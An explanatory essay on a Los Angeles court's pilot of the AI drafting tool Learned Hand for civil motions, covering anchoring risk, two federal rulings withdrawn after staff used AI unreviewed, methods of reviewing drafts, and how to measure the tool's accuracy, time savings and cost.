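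These results are encouraging, but most of the requirements involved finding a date, an address or a balance in the file. Tracing who had owned the debt took more reasoning, and students caught only half of the cases that were defective on that requirement, with or without the assistant. This is weak evidence because there were only six such cases. Still, deciding whether a jury could doubt the inspection log is more like tracing ownership than finding a balance.

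The study also found errors in unaided review. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 default judgments that the court had already granted and found that 4% had defects that should have blocked the judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. A fair test of anchoring would compare a judge who has a draft with the same judge working without one under ordinary time pressure, since nobody has unlimited time to review these files.

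The largest field experiment, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. Districts with more judges from the first group resolved more cases. A district with a typical share of them resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, so the extra speed did not obviously make decisions worse.

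But appeals are a crude measure of whether a draft sways a judge. A party who never learns that a draft left out a key document may not appeal, and a judge can rely on a draft in a case nobody appeals. Pakistan's trial courts also have fewer staff and less research support than those in Los Angeles. Neither experiment had judges rule on the same motion with and without an AI draft, the comparison needed to test the objection.

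Anchoring also does less damage when the drafts are good. Ehrlich, a California lawyer, writes in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* (2026) that AI can already read the papers on a motion and quickly draft a competent tentative ruling. If he is right, a judge who stays close to the draft will usually reach a sound answer. The remaining danger is in the minority of motions where the draft is wrong but reads well.

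### The comparison with research attorneys

The court answers its critics that research attorneys have always drafted for judges. Hochman's statement supports this reply, because he described the influence of clerks and assistants before applying the point to software. If proposed results sway judges unacceptably, judges should also stop accepting them from research attorneys, which few critics of the pilot ask for.

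A draft written by a person can shape a ruling in ways the judge never notices. In *Invisible Judgments*, Dominguez Braswell (2026) describes this from her own work as a federal magistrate judge in Colorado. Before a memo reaches her, a law clerk has decided how to describe the issues, what belongs in the timeline and which cases matter. She writes that by the time she rules, she cannot identify every small choice that led to her decision.

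The comparison is weaker for judges who have little help. For a judge like Schwartz, who has a third of one attorney's time, the software would often introduce an anchor where there was none, but it would also provide a second reading of the file.

The comparison also fails because the program's errors may not be independent. As Kralik warned, it could repeat the same misreading for all six judges. A model can also lean consistently in one direction. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but the sympathetic portrayal did not. Many people would welcome that lean in a judge, but judges who start from the same model's drafts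 would all start with the same lean, whereas human drafters differ. However, the company can correct a mistake in the program for everybody at once.

Another difference is how reliably the drafter can explain the draft. If a research attorney's draft left out the employee's time card, the judge could ask why, and the attorney might admit that she never opened that exhibit. Learned Hand also takes follow-up questions, and a pointed one might reveal the time card, but the tool's explanation for the omission would be less dependable. Worledge and colleagues cite research showing that a model's explanation does not necessarily reflect how it reached its answer. An attorney can give a false explanation too, but a judge who has worked with her for years has some basis for recognizing it.

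The attorney also risks losing a job and a professional licence. The company could lose its contract if its drafts were poor, but the judge would still have nobody to hold responsible for a particular paragraph. The judge answers for the ruling either way, so the difference is how much care the judge can expect to have gone into the draft.

### Two federal rulings that escaped review

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors after their staff had used AI. Both courtrooms had review procedures, but the rulings became public without going through them.

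The first ruling came from Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey, in a lawsuit by investors against the company CorMedix. His opinion of 30 June stayed on the court's public docket for about three weeks. On 22 July, the defendants' lawyers wrote to him about its mistakes. Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed these mistakes in a letter to the judge. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that did not appear in the sources it cited. It also attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them, and said courts had denied motions to dismiss when they had granted them.

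In his reply, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. Neals had banned generative AI for researching and drafting opinions, but only by word of mouth. His drafts normally go through several levels of review, including a citation check, but somebody put this early draft on the docket before any of that review.

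Neals removed the opinion the day after the lawyers' letter and issued a new one on 19 August that again denied the motion to dismiss. Grassley complained that the new opinion never mentioned the old one. Neals pointed to a footnote in the new opinion, which acknowledged that the court had inadvertently issued a preliminary draft but did not mention AI. He has since put his ban in writing and strengthened his review process.

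The second ruling was a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that keeps things as they are until the court can hear more. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued it on 20 July in a lawsuit by a teachers' federation against state officials. According to Grassley's (2025) letter to him, the order named people who were not parties, misquoted the state law at issue, made claims the record did not support, and relied on sworn declarations from four people who appeared nowhere in the case.

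The defendants raised the errors two days later, and Wingate replaced the order the next day. In August he called the mistakes "clerical" and said no further explanation was warranted, but in October he explained them (Wingate, 2025). A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket. Again, somebody had posted an early draft without the usual review. Wingate described this as a lapse in human oversight and said that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information, not an error in the core legal reasoning.

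He now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him. His staff must also print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. The printing rule would help with errors like those in the New Jersey opinion, but it would have done little about the worst ones in his own order. Those involved declarations that did not exist, which someone could have discovered only by looking for them in the court's file.

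Neither letter says how an early draft came to be issued under the judge's name or whether the judge had read it. The Washington Times (2025) reports that both judges signed the final rulings. Bloomberg Government's *Judges Admit to AI Use After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025) says the episode raised questions about how closely judges check what is issued in their names.

These cases are weak evidence about anchoring, because no one reviewed the drafts. They are better evidence about the Los Angeles requirement that judges review drafts, which does not stop anyone from posting an unreviewed one, especially with a 3 p.m. deadline. The court could reduce this risk by having its own system block the posting of a tentative ruling until the judge has signed off on that exact version.

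In both cases the opposing lawyers caught the errors, and a litigant without a lawyer might not have. The federal courts' interim guidance on AI went out on 31 July 2025, just after both rulings. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that the guidance cautions against delegating decisions to AI and recommends that users independently verify everything AI produces.

### Ways to review a draft

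Independent verification catches false quotations, but a judge who verifies every line can still be anchored by the draft. The simplest remedy is for the judge to form a view before seeing a draft. Rachlinski and Wistrich list avoiding exposure to anchors among the few things likely to help, and Schlegel's sequence does this by having the judge set the direction before the software drafts.

A less strict version would let the software prepare the draft but have the judge write a line or two on how she would rule before opening it. In the supermarket case, she might read the briefs and note, "Deny because a jury could doubt the 3:50 inspection." If the draft granted the motion, she would see the disagreement at once and need a reason to change her mind.

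Dominguez Braswell wants software to build in such pauses. It would record the judge's first leaning and show it again at the end, or compare the judge's description of the issues with the parties' to show whether the judge had simply adopted one side's. She warns that a badly designed pause could harden a first instinct without testing it, and that the stored notes would need the same protection as a judge's private papers. She says designers should test whether such features work rather than presume they do.

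Another method is to ask the software for the best case on each side. Rachlinski and Wistrich report that, for numbers, adding a second, opposing anchor doesn't work, because people tend to fix on one of the two. Opposing arguments may work better, since the judge can compare their reasons. But when both sides have good lawyers, the judge already has those arguments in the briefs. The method would add most when one party has no lawyer, as with the injured roofer representing himself.

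The best-supported approach is for the software to point the judge to evidence instead of conclusions. Worledge and colleagues cite studies in which explanations that let people check the evidence reduced over-reliance on AI, while explanations in the model's own words increased it. They also describe an experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints with AI help. Highlighting the important passages cut the time by 30% with no measurable loss of quality, but AI summaries on their own improved neither speed nor quality. In the supermarket case, the software would show the judge the log, the employee's testimony and the time card side by side, without proposing a result.

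Some judges already use AI in roughly this way. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, prepares for a hearing by having an AI tool produce a timeline and a list of the parties' claims (Wu, 2026, *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*). He says his law clerks would otherwise spend 30 minutes to an hour on the timeline. A timeline can still leave something out, but it doesn't include a recommendation about who should win.

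Training can also change what judges ask AI to do. In Pakistan, judges who learned how to use JudgeGPT used it more to improve and summarise text and less to generate whole documents. Mehmood and colleagues think such uses are more likely to leave the decision to the judge, though they did not measure whether trained judges were harder to sway.

A checklist might also help. Even without AI, the law students in the Los Angeles study rejected more defective cases than the court had, and the researchers suspect this was partly because the students had an explicit list of requirements. For summary judgment, before seeing the draft's result, the judge could mark for each disputed fact whether a reasonable jury could find for the party opposing the motion.

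Most of these methods reduce the time the software saves. A judge who reads the briefs before opening the draft saves time on research and writing, but not on reading. Dominguez Braswell thinks a good pause should take only seconds, but she expects software makers to resist adding pauses because they slow the user down and make the product look less efficient.

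## How the court will judge success

Slayton told CalMatters in May 2026 that the court will evaluate Learned Hand every quarter to decide how to use it in the future. He did not explain what an evaluation involves. A court spokesperson later said that the tool has to meet the court's standards for law clerks and research attorneys, which are "accurate legal research, sound analysis, neutral and judge-ready writing" and reliable work that helps judges decide.

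The court has not published a threshold, such as a maximum error rate, for giving the tool to more judges or other divisions. Officials would not tell CalMatters in detail how they will decide whether criminal and family courts can use it safely, and Riverside County has set no criteria for expansion either. By December 2026 the Los Angeles pilot had run long enough for three quarterly evaluations. Neither the court nor the company appears to have published results from any of them or announced a decision to extend, expand or end the pilot.

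The spokesperson's standards all concern the quality of the work, not its speed, so the tool could meet them all without saving any time. Yet efficiency was one of the court's stated aims in March, and Learned Hand said the partnership would explore effects on "efficient case management".

The standards also include no numbers. Six judges could evaluate a program by reading its work over months, as a supervisor does with a research attorney. But a judge who likes using the tool and one who distrusts it might describe the same drafts very differently, and the public would have no way to tell who was right.

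### A measure for each aim

Some court software is easy to measure. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025), in *JudgeGPT*, a law review article unrelated to the Pakistani tool of that name, describe a system in Palm Beach County, Florida, that reads electronic filings and fills in docket sheets. It reportedly made processing four times as fast and saved about $2.5 million a year. A docket sheet is either right or wrong, and a clerk can count how many the office finishes in a day. Rulings are harder to count, but each of the aims that the court and the company have stated suggests something the court could record:

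| Stated aim | Possible measure | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient work | Hours per motion, including review | Whether the ruling is sound |
| Accurate research and sound analysis | Serious errors per draft | Errors the reviewer overlooks |
| Judge-ready writing | Share of drafts that judges rewrite | Whether a judge left a draft alone because it was good or because she skimmed it |
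| Efficient case management | Days from filing a motion to the ruling | Whether the tool caused the change, or new judges or fewer filings did |
| Reliable work | Reversals on appeal | Mistakes that nobody appeals |
| Neutrality | Differences in results between groups of parties | Whether the groups had equally strong cases |

Several of these measures need careful definitions before counting begins. A serious error could mean one that might change the result or the reasons for it. Leaving the employee's time card out of the supermarket draft would count, but a wrong page number usually would not. The count of rewritten drafts should likewise depend on changes in substance, because adding one sentence about the time card changes the ruling more than rephrasing ten paragraphs does.

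Appeals are a slow measure, because few from a one-year pilot would finish before the pilot did. In summary judgment they are also lopsided. The shopper can appeal if the judge wrongly ends her case, but if the judge wrongly lets it continue, the store ordinarily can't appeal at that point and has to ask the Court of Appeal to step in, which it may decline to do. Reversals would therefore reveal more of the drafts that wrongly ended cases than of the drafts that wrongly let them continue.

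Neutrality is the hardest aim to measure from results alone. People without lawyers will probably lose more motions than people with them, partly because their papers are weaker, so a gap between the groups doesn't prove the software is biased. Worledge and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their default judgment assistant with swapped names, and found no meaningful difference in its accuracy across defendants' apparent race and gender. That is reassuring for a tool that checks documents against a list, but one that weighs testimony and writes reasons could be biased in more ways, including some that swapping names would not reveal, such as favouring whichever side filed the longer brief.

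### What old motions can reveal

The court says it is using only motions that judges have already decided, which suit some of these measures well. It can count the errors in each draft, time how long an attorney needs to check it, and compare it with the judge's ruling. But drafts for decided motions can't shorten anyone's wait for a ruling or show how much they would have swayed the judge, who ruled without one. There are also no appeals to measure, because no draft becomes a ruling.

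When testers compare a draft with an old ruling, the fairest match is the judge's tentative ruling, because the final order may reflect something a lawyer said at the hearing. But the court posts tentative rulings online, so the language model may have been trained on the ruling it is supposed to reproduce. Testers can reduce that risk by choosing motions that judges decided after the developers finished training the model.

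A high rate of agreement can also mean very little. If judges denied 70 of 100 old motions for summary judgment, a program that always recommended denial would match 70 of the rulings.

The debt collection files that Worledge and colleagues audited are an extreme case. The court had granted every one, so a program that approved everything would have agreed with the court every time. It would have approved even the defective files, including the 32% with errors that the company should have fixed by amending its papers first. A tool graded against those rulings would have scored worse for catching the defects than for missing them.

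The researchers therefore wrote a new answer key. Court attorneys and judges helped them draft detailed guidelines, which trained law students applied to each file from scratch. The students spent 14 minutes per file on average, while the court's attorneys have about four. Three students assessed each file independently, and the majority answer counted. The team used 20 of the files to develop the assistant and kept the other 168 for testing, so that nobody could tune the assistant to the test files.

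The students did not always agree, even on a checklist. They agreed 92% of the time on whether the evidence supported the balance of the debt, but two people will often agree by chance when most files meet a requirement. They scored 0.50 on a scale that corrects for this, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experienced lawyers would probably disagree more over whether a jury could doubt an inspection log.

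Human work can be incomplete as well as wrong. Justice Stephen Breyer's 2010 dissent in the US Supreme Court included a 43-page appendix listing federal officials whom the president can remove only for cause. Ho and Martin report that when Stanford researchers gave the same task to an AI system called STARA, it found 93% of the officials on his list in under an hour, plus at least eight more who plausibly belonged there. One was the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose protection the Supreme Court struck down about a decade after the dissent. An evaluator who used Breyer's appendix as the answer key would have marked STARA wrong for including the director.

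The software's draft can also match the judge's ruling when both are wrong. In the supermarket case, the judge might miss the employee's break and grant summary judgment, and the software might later miss it too.

The Michigan Supreme Court compared the tool with its own past work, then contracted for it in August 2025. Learned Hand says the comparison was meant to ensure "accuracy, transparency, and legal fidelity". The results evidently satisfied the court, but without figures, outsiders can't tell how often the tool and the court disagreed, or which was right when they did.

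Even if Michigan's figures were public, its experience would apply only partly to Los Angeles. A supreme court works mainly from a record that lower courts have already built, and its central task is to settle the law. A Los Angeles civil judge often has to find the few facts that matter in hundreds of pages that no court has sorted before. Klapper said in March that the Los Angeles court had also put his company through a "rigorous evaluation" before the partnership, but the announcement doesn't describe it.

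### How many drafts are enough

If six judges each tested 25 drafts and found no serious errors in any of the 150, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 2%.

If the true rate is *p*, the chance that a single draft is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 150 are clean is (1 − *p*)^150. At a rate of 2%, that is 0.98^150, or about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean run even less likely, so the court could say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 2%. Statisticians have a shortcut for this, called the rule of three, which divides three by the number of clean trials. Three divided by 150 is 2%.

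Whether a 2% rate of serious errors is acceptable depends on how widely the court uses the tool. Over 10,000 motions a year, that rate would mean 200 drafts with a serious error, and the court would depend on judges to catch them. To bring the upper limit on the rate down to 0.5%, the court would need 600 drafts without a serious error.

The limit also applies only to motions like those in the test. If 30 of the 150 were class-action settlements and reviewers found no serious errors in those drafts, the error rate for such motions could still be as high as 10%. The same problem arises when the company replaces one of the language models behind the tool. If it did so twice during the test, leaving about 50 drafts from each version, the rate for the latest version could be as high as 6% even if reviewers found no serious errors in its drafts. The calculation also assumes that reviewers find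 every serious error. If they find only half, the limit for the whole test doubles to 4%.

If three attorneys each spent eight hours deciding an old motion afresh, without seeing the old ruling or the draft, 150 motions would take 3,600 hours, about two years' work for one attorney. Reviewing 30 motions this way would take 720 hours, but 30 are too few to rule out a worrying error rate. As a compromise, one attorney could check every draft, with the three-attorney review reserved for a random sample and for every draft that disagrees with the old ruling.

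The court also needs the same figures for its own staff. Serious errors in 2% of the tool's drafts would be an improvement if research attorneys make them in 4% of theirs, but a step backwards if the attorneys' rate is 1%. The quality of people's work varies widely. In the blinded study of contract law professors that Ho and Martin cite, graders rated 3.5% of the AI answers harmful, but nearly 40% of one professor's. The spokesperson says the court expects the same of the tool as of its attorneys, so reviewers could grade both kinds of draft together without knowing which ones the tool wrote.

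### Whether the tool saves time

Controlled studies make it likely that the tool speeds up drafting. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly gave some law students GPT-4 for realistic legal tasks, then graded the work without knowing which students had used GPT-4. The students with GPT-4 were much faster on every kind of task. Their work was only slightly and inconsistently better, and the least skilled students improved the most.

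GPT-4 is now several generations old. *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a trial published in March 2025, tested two newer tools: o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, a commercial product that retrieves legal sources, as Learned Hand apparently does. The trial involved 127 law students, according to BABL AI's *Study Shows Legal AI Tools Can Improve Work Quality, Speed*. Both tools clearly improved the quality of the students' work. On five of the six tasks, productivity rose by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and by 34% to 140% with o1-preview. If the whole gain came from speed, an hour-long task would take 25 to 45 minutes.

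Today's models are far more capable and may help more with a draft than these figures suggest, but a court would probably save less time. The tasks imitated the work of a junior associate at a law firm, and the gains were especially large for persuasive letters, which are unlike neutral rulings. Each student also worked alone, so the results leave out the time a judge or other reviewer would spend checking the work.

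That second step can cancel the saving. *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, an Insurance Thought Leadership article by one of the trial's authors, says that reviewing and correcting AI-assisted work has often taken longer than doing the work without AI, or led to worse results, particularly when the lawyers are highly skilled or precision matters more than cost. Both conditions hold in a courtroom. He thinks the evidence is now turning in AI's favour, and says the right test is whether lawyers with AI outperform comparable lawyers without it.

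Worledge and colleagues ran that test on real Los Angeles case files in their default judgment study. Students were about six percentage points more accurate with the assistant, a smaller gain than an early report on the same project suggested. In that report, Ferrari and colleagues relayed a finding that AI might detect errors in up to 10% of cases, against 1% for human review. The two results measure different things, but the later one is more useful to a court because it describes people using the tool.

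If the tool cuts the drafting time for a motion from eight hours to five but adds an hour of review, the court saves two hours. A report that counted only drafting time would put the saving at three hours, overstating it by half.

The court should also record attorneys' hours and judges' hours separately, because the tool could shift work from attorneys to judges. Suppose it saves a research attorney three hours on a motion but the judge spends one more hour reviewing. A judge who rules on seven such motions a week would spend seven more hours on review, roughly all the time the Judicial Council's analysts allow a judge for cases in a day.

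**In Illustration 3, hearing slots are the bottleneck.** A courtroom can hear three long motions a week and has 60 on its calendar, so a lawyer who books today waits 20 weeks. With the saving from Illustration 2, staff can prepare four motions in the 24 hours that three used to take. If the judge still hears three a week, the wait is still 20 weeks.

The wait shrinks only if the judge opens a fourth weekly slot. If lawyers keep booking three new motions a week, the queue would then fall by one a week. After ten weeks, it would have dropped from 60 motions to 50, and at four a week the wait would be twelve and a half weeks. The wait for summary judgment could not fall much further, because the law requires at least 81 days' notice, or nearly 12 weeks.

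If Riff is right that limited research attorney capacity causes the delay, judges in the pilot should be able to add hearings once they use the tool on live motions. The court could test his explanation directly by using its own calendars to count the motions each courtroom hears per week. It would need to compare the six pilot courtrooms with similar ones that don't have the tool, since filling a vacancy could shorten waits everywhere. Choosing the courtrooms at random would also help, because judges keen to try new software may already run their calendars differently.

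### What the contract has to save

The contract costs about $52,000 per participating judge. If a research attorney costs the court $150,000 a year in pay and benefits, that is about a third of the cost of an attorney. The $150,000 is an illustrative round number, not a figure from the court's pay scale. For a judge in Schwartz's position, who has only about a third of an attorney's time, the same money could double that time.

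If an attorney's time costs $88 an hour, the software would have to save about 590 attorney hours per judge each year to cover its cost. At two hours saved per motion, each judge would need to use it on about 295 motions a year, or seven a week. The courtroom in Illustration 3 hears three long motions a week, so the time saved there would be worth about $22,000 a year, less than half the software's cost. The software would come closer to covering its cost if it also saved time on shorter motions, or if attorneys cost more. If an attorney cost $200,000 a year, it would break even at about five motions a week.

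This comparison is biased against the tool in two ways. Part of the contract covers possible tests in other divisions, so dividing the whole price among six civil judges overstates the cost per judge. Attorney hours also don't measure the value of earlier hearings to the parties. The injured roofer who can't work, for example, would gain a great deal from a ruling two months sooner.

It is also generous because it values the judge's extra hour of review at an attorney's rate. It leaves out the time that judges and staff spend on training and evaluation. The tool also saves no hours while the court tests it only on decided motions, because someone has already done that work. For now, the court is paying to learn whether to use the tool, so much of what it gets for its $314,000 depends on the quality of the evaluation.

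### Who should run the tests

The company has an obvious interest in a good result, and officials who chose the product may be reluctant to find that it failed. *There's No Free Benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how organisations can capture, weaken or abuse the standard tests used for legal AI. It recommends no single design, since a good one depends on the money and expertise available, but it argues that choosing who runs a test needs as much care as deciding its content.

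A court could weaken its own test without meaning to. For example, a reviewer who finds that a draft left out a declaration might then decide that the omission wasn't serious. Researchers guard against this by committing to a plan in advance. Barry et al. (2024), in *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, publicly registered their plan for the trial of Vincent AI and o1-preview, naming the tools, the six tasks and the kinds of results they would measure. The Los Angeles court could easily do the same by publishing, before each quarterly evaluation, its definition of a serious error and the rate it would accept.

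Ho and Martin go further. In August 2026 they proposed that the judiciary run its own secure testing environment, or "playground", where judges could put the same research question to several companies' models, inspect the sources and intermediate steps, and compare the answers with conventional research and known outcomes. The system would record the model and version behind every answer. Contracts would require suppliers to announce significant changes to their models, which would help with the problem of mixed versions in Illustration 1. Courts would also hold regular sessions to discuss failures and how long checking takes.

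The idea for the playground comes from a platform at Stanford University, which needs one or two full-time engineers, a part-time employee and some contractors. The models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month for nearly 40,000 students, faculty and staff. At $30,000 a month, they would cost $360,000 a year, a little more than the Los Angeles court is paying to give six judges and their attorneys one product. This comparison makes the playground look like a better deal than it is, because a general chatbot lacks Learned Hand's workflows for each type of motion and its links to the case file, and many of those 40,000 people may hardly use the Stanford platform.

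But a playground would let the court test whether those extra features are worth the price. It could run the same 150 decided motions through Learned Hand and through a general model from one of the company's own suppliers, then have reviewers grade both sets of drafts without knowing which was which. If the general model did as well, the court would have a strong reason not to renew. Courts can't count on outsiders to make such comparisons. Ho and Martin report that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which sell the best-known legal research products, opted out of some efforts to benchmark those products. A court that wants to publish test results should therefore secure the right to do so in its contract.

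State courts already have a more limited environment of this kind. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a nonprofit that advises them, offers court staff a tool based on ChatGPT that keeps their data in its own protected cloud, as NCSC's *AI sandbox* explains. Staff can use it to practise writing prompts and working with documents. It is built around one company's model, so it is better suited to learning than to the side-by-side comparisons Ho and Martin have in mind.

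Shared testing would also ease the shortage of drafts. The center has counted more than 50 courts testing AI for research, document review or case management, according to Ferrari and colleagues. If ten courts each tested 150 drafts from the same version of a tool, on similar motions and with the same definition of a serious error, and found no serious errors, the upper limit on the error rate would fall from 2% for one court's drafts to 0.2% for all 1,500.
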